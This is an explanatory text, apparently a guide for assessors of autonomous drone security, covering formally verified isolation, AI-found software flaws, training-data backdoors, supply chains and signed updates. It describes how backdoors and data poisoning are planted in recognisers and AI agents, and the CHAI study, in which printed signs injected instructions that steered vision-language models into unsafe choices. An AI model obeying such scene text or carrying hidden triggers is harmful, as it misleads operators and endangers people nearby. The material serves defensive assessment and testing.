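DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to make isolation more dependable through formal verification. This means proving mathematically that a program matches a written specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

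In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how the red team tested the aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. The testers had the source code and the documents and sat in on design meetings. In the first test, they easily took remote control of both aircraft. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA, but by 2013 the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

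The repair used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that engineers first moved the existing mission software into a virtual machine on top of the kernel. This move added no security by itself. They then split the software into partitions connected by restricted channels, and rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts. They left the camera software unchanged on an ordinary Linux system that everyone expected to have vulnerabilities.

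The red team then spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave the testers full control of the camera partition, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 they repeated the attack during a flight in Arizona, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems without affecting the safe operation of the aircraft. (The developers mention one safety pilot on board, DARPA two test pilots.)

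This is unusually good evidence because the testers knew more than most enemies would and started from inside the aircraft. But it shows only that one team failed in a limited time. The proofs matter more because they cover every possible input within their scope.

### What the HACMS proofs covered

seL4's developers proved that its C code meets its specification. They also proved that a partition can never gain more rights than the system's policy allows, or change or read data without the policy's permission. For the vehicles, Fisher lists proofs of memory safety and of protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages.

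The developers acknowledge several gaps. They assumed that the encryption was strong and correctly implemented. They excluded radio jamming and timing channels, through which a partition can leak information by how long its operations take. The argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal, and the network component was ordinary C code.

DARPA's summary is bolder, reporting that researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods" and that such proofs imply "someone cannot hack it". But formal methods vary in strength. For example, the helicopter's new mission manager was written in a language that rules out memory errors, but that does not show that it makes the right decisions. An assessor who hears that code is "formally verified" should ask which property the maker proved, for which version, and under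 what assumptions.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the HACMS autopilot rejects malformed and unauthenticated messages but is still vulnerable if the protocol allows a well-formed message to do harm. An intruder at the ground station could send such a message.

The most important gap for an autonomous weapon is that isolation does not stop a compromised camera partition from sending incorrect data. On the helicopter, that was the worst such a partition could do, and the mission manager checked the data it received. On the example drone, the incorrect data could be a label for a radar truck that does not exist. Isolation would keep an intruder in the camera partition away from the motors and the keys, but the flight code would still act on the false label.

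The HACMS autopilot never saw wide use. DARPA concedes that the methods take expertise and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones, but seL4's developers say the approach can cost less than traditional testing. Designers can now add isolation without rewriting all their software. In 2025 Collins Aerospace ran its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, inside an isolated partition on seL4 for a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware.

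### AI has made flaws cheap to find

The error in the virtual machine monitor was one of thousands that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues at the company gave it a short prompt to look for a vulnerability and let it work alone. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars per finding. One of the flaws was 27 years old. The model also found a flaw in a widely used video library that human review and automated testing had missed for 16 years.

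AI also reduces the skill attackers need. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a flaw in the evening and had a working attack the next morning. In November, the journalist Otto (2026) described in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* finding a critical flaw in a website plugin in six hours, with two free AI models and no coding experience. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* reports the first case in which Google's analysts identified an attacker who had used AI to find an unknown flaw and develop an exploit for it.

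Defenders have the same tools. DARPA reports that in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68% of those, at an average cost of around $152 per task.

The best evidence on who has gained is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing. The project gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Mythos Preview. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers did not exploit a larger number of them.

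Weapon owners may not share that advantage because their patches take longer to test and install. In the meantime, more disclosures give an enemy more known flaws to try. Carlini and colleagues also found that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into working attacks and can search software for flaws without its source code. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could use a similar model to search its software.

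An assessor should therefore expect the maker to have scanned its code with AI models, and should ask how many it used. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. One appeared in the results of all three models, 20 in the results of two, and 100 in the results of only one.

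Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species a survey missed from the numbers seen once and twice. Applied to three scans, it gives

missed flaws ≈ (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167.

The estimate is rough, and some of the 121 may be harmless. But it suggests that all three models together missed more flaws than they found, so a clean report from one of them is weak evidence that there are no flaws.

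### Data poisoning and backdoors

No scan of the code will find a fault that training put into the recogniser. Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its total error over all the images:

total error = error on genuine images + error on poisoned images

Suppose an enemy adds pictures to the training data that show radar trucks with a small orange square on the roof, labelled "farm truck". The model can reduce its training error by learning both what radar trucks look like and that an orange square means "farm truck", which is a backdoor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which a yellow square made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The opposite backdoor is more dangerous in a weapon, because a mark on a bus could make the recogniser label the bus a radar truck.

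A backdoored model can pass an accuracy test because the test images almost never contain the trigger. Let A be the model's accuracy on ordinary images, B its accuracy on images with the trigger, and p the share of test images that contain it. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − p) × A + p × B.

With A = 95%, B = 0 and 5 orange squares among 10,000 test images, the result is 94.95%. Chance typically moves the result of such a test by about 0.2 percentage points, four times as much as the backdoor does.

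Testers cannot try every trigger either. A square of 10 by 10 cells, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and varying the colour, size or position adds more.

Inspecting the training images helps only if the attacker altered them. The survey cites a 2023 result in which attackers planted a trigger by changing only the labels, so reviewers have to check each label against its image. It also describes a risk from compression. Developers often round a model's numbers so that it fits on a small computer, and researchers have built models that behave normally until rounding triggers hidden behaviour. The assessor should therefore test the compressed file that the drone will carry, because a good result for the larger original does not show that the compressed version is safe.

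Experiments on language models indicate that an attacker may need very little bad data. These models often consult a collection of stored documents before they answer. *SOK: A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of such a collection steered the answers to chosen questions 70% of the time. In a library of 10,000 vehicle descriptions, that would be ten entries. In a 2026 experiment the paper also cites, attackers without access to a model's stored memory planted false records in it through ordinary queries, with an average success rate of about 77%.

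The percentages from both experiments do not apply to the example drone's recogniser, because the experiments altered material that a model consults, whereas the orange square alters what the recogniser learns. The results still weaken any assurance that a tiny share of bad data is harmless. Yang and colleagues also describe backdoored AI agents that performed their normal tasks as well as before, which is consistent with the accuracy formula.

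### CHAI: printed signs taken as orders

An enemy can influence a vision-language model without tampering with its training data, by putting text where the camera will see it. The model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of the scene together, and nothing in its design reliably separates the two. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested the effect of placing a sign written for the model in the scene.

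The attack used one language model to propose short phrases, tried each on the target model, and then searched for the most effective combination of wording and colours. The attacker in the study could not see inside the target model but could query it freely, and knew its task and its developers' written instructions.

The researchers tested three systems on images, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with the smaller InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. In the landing test, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker wanted it to choose the other. The attacker wanted DriveLM, a driving system, to act wrongly, for example by moving off while pedestrians crossed. CloudTrack uses a description of an object to find and follow it from the air, and the attacker wanted it to follow the wrong car. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on the scenes used to design the signs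 and on new scenes.

| System | GPT-4o, design scenes | GPT-4o, new scenes | InternVL2.5, design scenes | InternVL2.5, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

Burbano and colleagues also report a peak of 95.5% for CloudTrack. The figures for InternVL2.5 overstate the effect of the signs, because that model often made the attacker's preferred choice without them. In new driving scenes it did so 33% of the time, so the attack added only 18 percentage points.

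The fourth system was a real robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. A printed sign made GPT-4o order the vehicle forward in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood nearby. The rates for InternVL2.5 were 54% and 42%. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

Whether a sign fools the model depends on both its wording and its colours. When pedestrians were crossing, GPT-4o ignored a sign reading "Go Onward" and another reading "Proceed", but it obeyed "Proceed" in different colours. In the landing test, well-chosen words worked 26% of the time in plain black and white and 73% of the time in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words worked only 6% of the time even in the best colours. But plain signs with the right words fooled CloudTrack in 87% of cases with GPT-4o, so an enemy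 may not always need optimised colours.

### What carries over to a weapon

None of the four systems was a weapon. A recogniser that only returns labels, like the one in the example drone, cannot follow instructions written on a sign. The result matters for weapons that use a vision-language model to choose where to search or to match vehicles against a description.

CloudTrack is the closest parallel. In its attack, a sign on a civilian car showed the name of a police force but gave no order, and the model identified the car as the police car it was searching for. Soldiers could do the same with a painted unit marking, which might also fool a human operator.

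The attack gets harder with distance because the letters cover fewer pixels. With the simple camera used earlier (f = 1,000), letters 30 centimetres high cover 15 pixels at 20 metres and 3 at 100 metres. To cover 10 pixels from a kilometre away, letters would have to be 10 metres high, which is hard to fit on a truck but possible on a large roof.

Newer models have overtaken both models in the study, which could help either attackers or defenders. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rates against GPT-4o to its better reading of text, so a more capable model may read a hostile sign more reliably. It may also be better at distinguishing the sign's text from a legitimate command. Only a test on the model in the weapon can show which effect is stronger.

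The researchers doubt that authentication can solve the problem in general, because a robot in a public street may need to obey a stranger with a stop sign. A weapon has far fewer legitimate commanders, so its designers can require every order to arrive over the authenticated link. It is hard to make the model follow that rule, because any writing in the scene still reaches it as part of the image. Blanking out all writing would remove the unauthorized orders, but it would also remove useful text, such as the word "hospital" on a roof.

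Limiting what the model's output can do is a firmer protection. Ordinary code can accept only a short list of actions from the planner, such as "search the next square", and reject anything that would change the permitted area, the target type or the need for permission to strike. A sign could then waste the drone's time or send it to the wrong square, but not widen its authority to attack.

### Is ordinary intrusion the bigger danger?

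*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, presents ordinary intrusion as the better option for attackers with access to the computers. On the example drone, for instance, an intruder who can edit the files can lower the threshold to 0.39 instead of computing a pattern that lifts a bus's score from 0.40 to 0.93.

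Intruders can also do harm without making the model less accurate, for example by slowing the system down, which the survey mentions. If the recogniser's output arrives half a second late, a drone flying at 50 metres a second has moved 25 metres since the camera took the picture. A test that scores only labels would miss the delay, so the assessor should also time the output.

This argument assumes that the attacker already has access. Getting access to a drone that has no network connection and accepts only signed files may be the hardest part of the attack, whereas anyone in the search area can put up a sign or a dummy. Intrusion is also easier to detect afterwards, because an altered file no longer matches the approved copy, while a poisoned recogniser still matches if it was already poisoned when the maker approved it.

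When flaws are easier to find, attackers can break in with less effort, which strengthens the survey's case. It makes sense to spend most of the testing time on ordinary software for a weapon with many connections, but to spend more of it on the training data and the scene the sensors observe for a sealed munition that is used only briefly, with its sensors pointed at enemy territory.

### What to demand from the maker

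The assessor should ask for evidence from the exact software that crews will load and note what each kind of evidence does not establish. Counting failed attacks can mislead. If 100 randomly chosen signs have no effect, the true success rate for such signs is probably below 3%, but an enemy will search for a sign that works.

| Check | What it cannot show |
|---|---|
| Start a red team inside the camera partition and see whether it can reach the controls or keys | That the labels and positions leaving the partition are true |
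| Read each formal proof with its assumptions, and match it to the delivered version | Anything outside the assumptions, or that the specification was right |
| Scan the code with several AI models and have people review the results | That no flaws remain |
| Send every parser large numbers of malformed messages | That a well-formed message is harmless |
| Test the compressed recogniser on the drone's own computer, with outsiders' images that include odd marks and stickers | That no untested trigger exists |
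| Compare a sample of training labels with their images | That the unsampled labels are right |
| Show any language-model planner signs in several languages, written by testers who know its instructions | That no other wording or colour would work |
| Feed the flight code forbidden planner outputs and confirm that it rejects them | That the permitted actions are wise |
| Time the recogniser's answers under full load | That an intruder could not slow it later |

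## Tracing parts and software back to their suppliers

A manufacturer can hand over all of this evidence without knowing who wrote much of the software or where the chips came from, because it buys most of its parts and takes much of its code from public projects. *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Wyatt, 2023) argues that autonomy makes this more serious because no person is present to catch a faulty component. A soldier may notice a misaligned rifle scope, but if a supplier fits the example drone's camera two degrees off and calibration doesn't catch the error, the drone will place a truck one kilometre away about 35 metres from its true position.

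### The supply chain of the example drone

The table lists the supply chain in reverse, starting from the finished drone. A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained on general images and the drone's developers then adapt. A compiler is a program that turns source code into the file a computer runs.

| Step | How a flaw could get in | How someone might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who assemble, repair or support the drone | A technician loads an altered file, or forgets to remove a test password | Compare the loaded files with the approved copies; review who had access |
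| Training data and pretrained models | A data seller mislabels images, on purpose or in haste; a stranger publishes a model file that contains malicious code | Trace each batch to its source; open model files first on an isolated computer |
| Development tools | An intruder alters the compiler, so that sound source code produces a bad program | Build the program again on independent machines and compare the results |
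| Open-source flight software | A volunteer overlooks an error, or contributes one deliberately | Review each change; scan the code |
| Radios, cameras and motors | A supplier substitutes a cheaper part, or leaves in remote access meant for repairs | Take sample units apart; record what they transmit |
| Chips | A broker sells counterfeits; a designer or factory adds a hidden function | Compare markings, X-ray images and behaviour with a chip of known origin |

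Attackers have already exploited the steps that involve models and tools. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. A common file format allowed a model file to run code as soon as a developer opened it, so the attack targeted the developer's computer. Malicious models that used the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

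In late 2022, attackers published a fake package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training machine-learning models. Developers who requested the component by its correct name got the fake because the installation program gave it priority, and the fake collected user names and files from their machines. An intruder with that kind of access could also alter training images or the image-recognition model.

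The survey recommends checking a model's signature or its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Passing either check does not show that the publisher was honest.

### What a list of components can and cannot show

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, including those that other components depend on. When someone announces a flaw in a component, the owner can search these lists to find which weapons contain it. Sugg's *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain* describes a tool from the research organisation CNA that found the same vulnerable package in the development kits of two unrelated flight controllers. An owner who bought one controller as a backup for the other might have been exposed to a common-mode failure without knowing it.

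Sugg reports that few drone makers produce these lists, partly because no binding rule requires them and small firms lack the staff. A White House order of 20 July 2026, *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials*, instructs the Pentagon to require a bill of materials that covers software and traces every part back to its raw materials. The Pentagon has until mid-January 2027 to write the guidance and another 90 days to issue regulations. Until then, an assessor who wants such a list should make sure the contract requires one.

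Sugg also writes that these lists ensure that only trusted and verified software goes into a drone, which is too strong. A list names a component but does not show that it is sound. Suppose the example drone's software has 300 components, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody has found. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%,

even if all 300 entries are correct. The list may also be incomplete, because the tools that compile it look for recognisable packages and can miss code that a programmer pasted in by hand.

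### XZ Utils: a hostile maintainer

XZ Utils is an open-source collection of compression software found on almost all Linux systems. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent nearly two years contributing to it, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. After being given permission to change the project's code, this person inserted a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor would have let a remote attacker bypass the login check and gain complete access to a computer, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* explains.

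The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund (2024) traced how the backdoor worked in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but the developers of several versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts a computer's services, and systemd's library depends on XZ. The attacker therefore reached a critical program through a component that OpenSSH's developers had not chosen.

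Most of the hidden code was in files that looked like samples for testing compression. The line that activated it was missing from the public source code and appeared only in the release packages that the project published for building the software. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some conditions, which made it harder to analyse. When the first version caused errors in a testing tool, the attacker adjusted the code in the next release and discussed the "fixes" on mailing lists. Because of those discussions, Freund thought that the maintainer was probably involved and that an intruder on the maintainer's computer was less likely.

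Freund found the backdoor because logins were using too much processor time. On his machine, a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most Linux users had received the affected versions.

A list of components would not have prevented the XZ Utils attack. An entry reading "XZ Utils 5.6.1" would have been accurate, but it would have matched no known flaw until the backdoor was disclosed. After that, an owner could have used the entry to find which machines to repair first.

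The case supports arguments both for and against open-source software. A stranger could earn control of a critical component, but an outsider could also investigate it without permission. A hostile employee at a closed supplier might do the same damage where no outsider can look. For the example drone, the ground station is more likely to be compromised, since its staff could easily blame a half-second delay on a slow network. The assessor should record how long routine operations take on a clean system and ask the maker to explain even small changes after an update.

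### Rebuilding the software independently

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Two teams compile the code separately and compare fingerprints:

fingerprint(build by maker) = fingerprint(build by assessor)

If an intruder has altered the program on the maker's build computer, the fingerprints will differ, but the check misses anything already in the source. Two honest teams that started from the XZ release package could both have produced the same backdoored library, with matching fingerprints. Comparing the release package with the public source code would have exposed the extra line, but not the code hidden in the test files, which was in both.

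The assessor should therefore ask which copy of the source code the maker rebuilt from, and whether anyone reviewed that copy. Both teams will also get matching files if they use the same corrupted compiler, so at least one should obtain its tools separately.

This method is harder to apply to the recogniser. Training usually involves random choices, and different processors round numbers differently, so a second training run rarely produces an identical model. The maker can record the images and settings it used, but an outsider may be unable to prove that these produced the delivered file.

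### Vetting suppliers and opening the hardware

The Pentagon's Blue UAS list contains drones that the military can buy after an independent review. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* describes the review's three main checks. A counterintelligence agency examines who owns and controls the manufacturer. One of six recognised assessors takes a drone apart and compares its parts with the bill of materials. A cyber assessment covers passwords, configuration and firmware.

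The teardowns have revealed counterfeit parts, undisclosed Chinese components and "wiped" chips of unknown origin. The cyber assessments have revealed an average of about ten vulnerabilities per drone. These problems appeared even though the manufacturers knew their products would be inspected, so an assessor should not accept a bill of materials without opening the hardware.

Ownership checks show who controls a supplier. They would not have stopped Jia Tan, the pseudonymous maintainer who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, because Jia Tan sold nothing and had no company to vet. They may also fail to reveal that an honest supplier bought its chips from a dishonest one.

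Teardowns are best at catching substitutions that affect the whole production run, which will show up in the first drone opened. They are much worse at catching a few altered units. If five drones in a fleet of 500 contain a doctored radio, inspectors who open ten at random have only about a 10% chance of finding one. To reach 95%, they would have to open about 225, and they might not be able to use those drones again. Even careful inspectors may identify a chip without learning everything its circuits can do, so isolation remains necessary.

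### US rules on foreign parts in 2026

A drone that the Pentagon can legally buy may still fail a particular programme's rules. Annual defence acts bar the Pentagon from buying drones made in China and certain other countries, and exclude components from named companies such as Huawei. Further limits on Chinese batteries and chips take effect in late 2027.

The Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion purchase of cheap one-way attack drones, goes beyond the law. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the invitation to manufacturers, requires drones and ground equipment to follow a stricter supply chain schedule. Applicants first assert that they comply, and the programme then verifies it. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the schedule covers 13 groups of components and tightens in stages. Since August 2026, flight controllers must come from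 assembly plants outside "covered countries", mainly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. By August 2027, a US entity must host and control the storage of the controllers' firmware code, and the government must be able to audit it on request.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, controls the civilian market. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, so new models cannot get the approval they need to be sold. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the original ban as overbroad. The FCC soon exempted drones on the Blue UAS list and products that met a test of American content. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended those exemptions to January 2028. It also proposed to stop sales of existing foreign models with military features, such as swarming or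 thermal imaging, except sales to the federal government.

Another rule, which took effect on 13 October 2026, bars certain equipment that contains processors or other "logic-bearing" components from companies on the list. Within days, the regulator blocked two products that contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that manufacturers have no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the ban.

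These rules measure different things, and some are poor guides to security. The American-content test requires domestic components to make up more than 65% of a product's cost. A $5,000 drone could pass with almost $1,750 of foreign parts, enough for a flight controller and a radio. An enemy would gain more from altering those than an expensive airframe. An assessor should therefore ask where each critical component came from, even if the drone as a whole counts as American.

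### How strong is the evidence of hidden access?

The FCC gives the official case for its ban in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). It warns that foreign components "could enable" surveillance, data theft and destructive operations over the United States. It also cites government guidance that someone could use software updates to disable foreign-made drones at will.

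This is evidence that foreign suppliers could do harm, but not that they have planted a backdoor. Any maker that controls a drone's updates, American or foreign, could disable the drone. If a chip's markings have been wiped, its origin is unknown, but that doesn't show that it contains hidden functions. The concern is still reasonable because an owner may not discover hidden access until an enemy uses it. It justifies applying the strictest rules to processors, radios and flight controllers because they handle data and commands.

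The argument for tracing parts to their suppliers is much weaker for motors. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's growing list of 'made in America' drones has a loophole* (2025) reports that most drones cleared for the Blue UAS list had Chinese motors, because the law covered only components that store or transmit data. After Israeli operatives blew up thousands of Hezbollah pagers in 2024, some people feared that motors might conceal explosives too. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought it would be hard to fit enough explosive into a small motor to do substantial damage. He also noted that people wore the pagers on their bodies, whereas soldiers handle a drone only briefly.

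The experts DefenseScoop interviewed were more worried that China would stop exporting motors. An assessor who looks only for backdoors would miss that risk, and the remedies for it are stockpiles and second suppliers.

### Cost, scarcity and false labels

A former defence official told DefenseScoop that a small Chinese motor costs $12 to $25, while an American one costs $100 to $225. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Pentagon official West described a first Drone Dominance order of 30,000 drones for about $150 million, or $5,000 each. At the lowest motor prices, four American motors would cost $400 instead of $48, adding $352, or about 7%, to the price of each drone.

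The scarcity of such motors is harder to overcome. The same former official guessed that American industry might make 100,000 a year, compared with 100 million in China. The American output would be enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, fewer than the first order alone. The guess dates from 2025 and may now be too low, since the FCC reports that US drone producers and related companies have received more than $4 billion since the ban began.

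Other components are also scarce. According to LB.ua (2026), more than 75% of drone flight controllers depend largely on Chinese production, including many in drones assembled in the United States or Europe. Gulf News' *300,000 drones ordered* cites a Pentagon estimate that 80,000 components in 1,900 US weapon systems rely on rare earth materials from China. A motor built in Ohio still depends on China if its magnets come from there.

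Strict rules on scarce goods also give dishonest sellers a reason to mislabel their products. In July 2026 the FCC began proceedings to revoke two approvals it had granted to Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. Inspectors for the Blue UAS list have found Chinese ground-station equipment and video goggles that met every item on the checklist but defeated its purpose. The assessor should trace purchase and shipping records back to the factory and compare them with what inspectors find inside the product.

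### What suppliers can do after delivery

A supplier can keep power over a weapon even if the component it supplied is genuine, well made and free of hidden code. The supplier may be able to switch off a service, restrict how the owner uses a product, or change how the product behaves.

Governments can use suppliers in this way too. In 2024 China imposed sanctions on the American drone company Skydio for selling drones to Taiwan, which sent the company "into a frenzy for new battery providers", the former official told DefenseScoop. A battery shortage first stops new production, whereas the provider of a service such as Starlink can withdraw it in the middle of a mission.

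Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes the authority the Pentagon used as one normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

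MeriTalk reports that the government defends the designation as lawful and based on national security, while Anthropic calls it illegal retaliation. Each side has a practical argument. Armed forces that build a model into their planning cannot replace it quickly, so a supplier's limits may constrain them at a bad moment. But an openly stated restriction differs from a hidden flaw because the buyer can plan around it or choose another supplier.

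In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the administration's wider ban on Claude, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause a separate designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 procurement law. Defence contractors therefore could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges questioned at a hearing in May whether a court could second-guess the decision.

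In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in the other case, and the government was expected to appeal. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still classified the company as a risk in early September.

An assessor cannot tell from the official label whether a supplier's software is sound, or conclude from its absence that the owner controls the weapon. The White House order of July 2026 requires contractors to screen suppliers at least for financial trouble, foreign control and limited production capacity. A financially sound domestic company might pass all three checks and still be able to forbid a use or withdraw a service.

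The assessor should list what each supplier can stop, forbid or change after delivery, and then test the list. For the example drone, the assessor could disconnect the ground station from every outside service for a month while crews plan missions, replace parts and fly. If a licence expires or a map server stops responding, the owner has found a dependency that a bill of materials might not show. A recogniser stored on the drone should keep working throughout, but its supplier may still be able to change it in the next update.

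## Controlling firmware updates and signing keys

An update can replace every safeguard on the example drone at once, so the drone needs a way to tell genuine files from altered ones. Most devices use digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into every drone. To sign a file, the maker calculates its fingerprint and then

signature = Sign(signing key, fingerprint).

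The drone recalculates the file's fingerprint and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, the test fails. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so an enemy who dismantles a captured drone can't use its key to sign updates for the rest of the fleet.

### One update from build to confirmation

Suppose version 13 of the flight code has the overflow described earlier, which lets a long status message move the edge of the permitted area. The maker fixes the overflow in version 14.

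| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A server compiles the reviewed source code | A corrupt build server adds code that nobody reviewed |
| Test | Testers run version 14 in simulators and on real drones | The corrupt server gives the testers a clean file and sends a different one for signing |
| Sign | Two people approve the signing of the tested file | A thief of the signing key signs a file of their own |
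| Deliver | A courier or network takes the file to a field laptop, which loads it by cable | A careless technician picks last year's file, or uses an infected laptop |
| Check on the device | The drone tests the signature, the drone model and the version number | The thief's file passes; a technician has left the drone in a maintenance mode that skips the test |
| Start up | Each stage of the software checks the next | The corrupt server's code starts normally, because its signature is genuine |
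| Confirm | The drone reports what it is running, and the crew records it | A technician updates 19 drones and ticks off 20; malicious code reports the expected version |

A maker can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but it doesn't stop a corrupt build server, because the people who approve signatures would approve the altered file in good faith. The assessor should therefore ask for evidence that

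fingerprint(tested file) = fingerprint(signed file) = fingerprint(running file).

Checking the first equality detects a file that someone swapped between testing and signing, but not code that the server added before the tests. Only an independent rebuild would detect that code. It is also worth comparing the module's log with the maker's releases. If the maker has released 14 files and the log lists 15 signatures, someone needs to explain the extra one.

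Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker could obtain an official update, take it apart, alter it and reinstall it to gain complete control of a drone. A working signature check blocks this attack. The assessor can test the check by changing one byte of an update and trying to install the altered update on a delivered drone.

### Secure boot

A check at installation doesn't help if someone later writes to the drone's memory directly. Secure boot repeats the check every time the drone starts:

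1. A small program in permanent memory checks the boot loader, the program that loads everything else.
2. The boot loader checks the kernel and the flight code.
3. The flight code checks the recogniser, the target library and the mission file.

If a check fails, the drone does not start. The whole chain depends on the first program and its public key, which engineers call the root of trust. An enemy who can replace that public key with their own can make any software pass the checks.

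Secure boot also has to be switched on and set up correctly. In December 2025 the US National Security Agency issued guidance (NSA, 2025) on configuration problems with the version of secure boot used in ordinary computers, which would include many field laptops. Even when configured correctly, secure boot checks files only at startup, so an attacker who exploits a memory error in flight can change the running program without altering the stored file.

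The final confirmation needs similar care, since malicious code can falsely report "version 14". In a more reliable design, the first program records the fingerprint of the next stage before running that stage. A separate chip, which later software can't alter, then signs the record together with a random number from the ground station. The random number prevents an old report from passing as new.

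### Reinstalling an old, flawed version

Version 13 still has a genuine signature after version 14 appears. A drone that checks only signatures would accept it again, and the overflow would return. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. The drone installs a file only if

signature is valid and version number ≥ counter.

Once version 14 has started and passed its self-tests, the drone raises the counter to 14. If it raised the counter earlier and version 14 then failed to start, it would have no software it could run. Raising the counter also means the owner can no longer easily return to an earlier version, so if version 14 turns out to have a worse fault, the maker has to issue a corrected version 15.

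The counter protects only drones that have already received the new version. A drone that has been in storage since it left the factory with version 9 will still accept version 13.

Old file formats can defeat rollback protection too. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* gives the example of Keras, a toolkit for neural networks. Its developers added a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code, but kept the unsafe behaviour for files from older versions, so an attacker could exploit an up-to-date copy with a file in the old format. The assessor should check that the drone rejects obsolete formats as well as old version numbers.

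### Why weapons are harder to update than phones

The example drone may spend ten years in a sealed canister with no connection, so its maker can't send it a correction overnight, as a phone maker usually can. Suppose a crew needs 40 minutes to open a canister, connect a laptop, install and confirm the update, and reseal the canister. Updating 500 drones would take about 333 crew-hours, or 21 eight-hour days for two crews.

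Storage also makes a stolen signing key more dangerous. Within days, the maker can have connected devices reject the key, but a stored drone will accept it until someone opens the canister. Designers can prepare by building in a second public key, whose matching private key stays offline and is used only to cancel and replace the first key.

The field laptop connects to many drones, so one infection can reach all of them. The laptop's own software may also be out of date, and removable drives can carry malware to it even if it never goes online, as happened at Creech Air Force Base.

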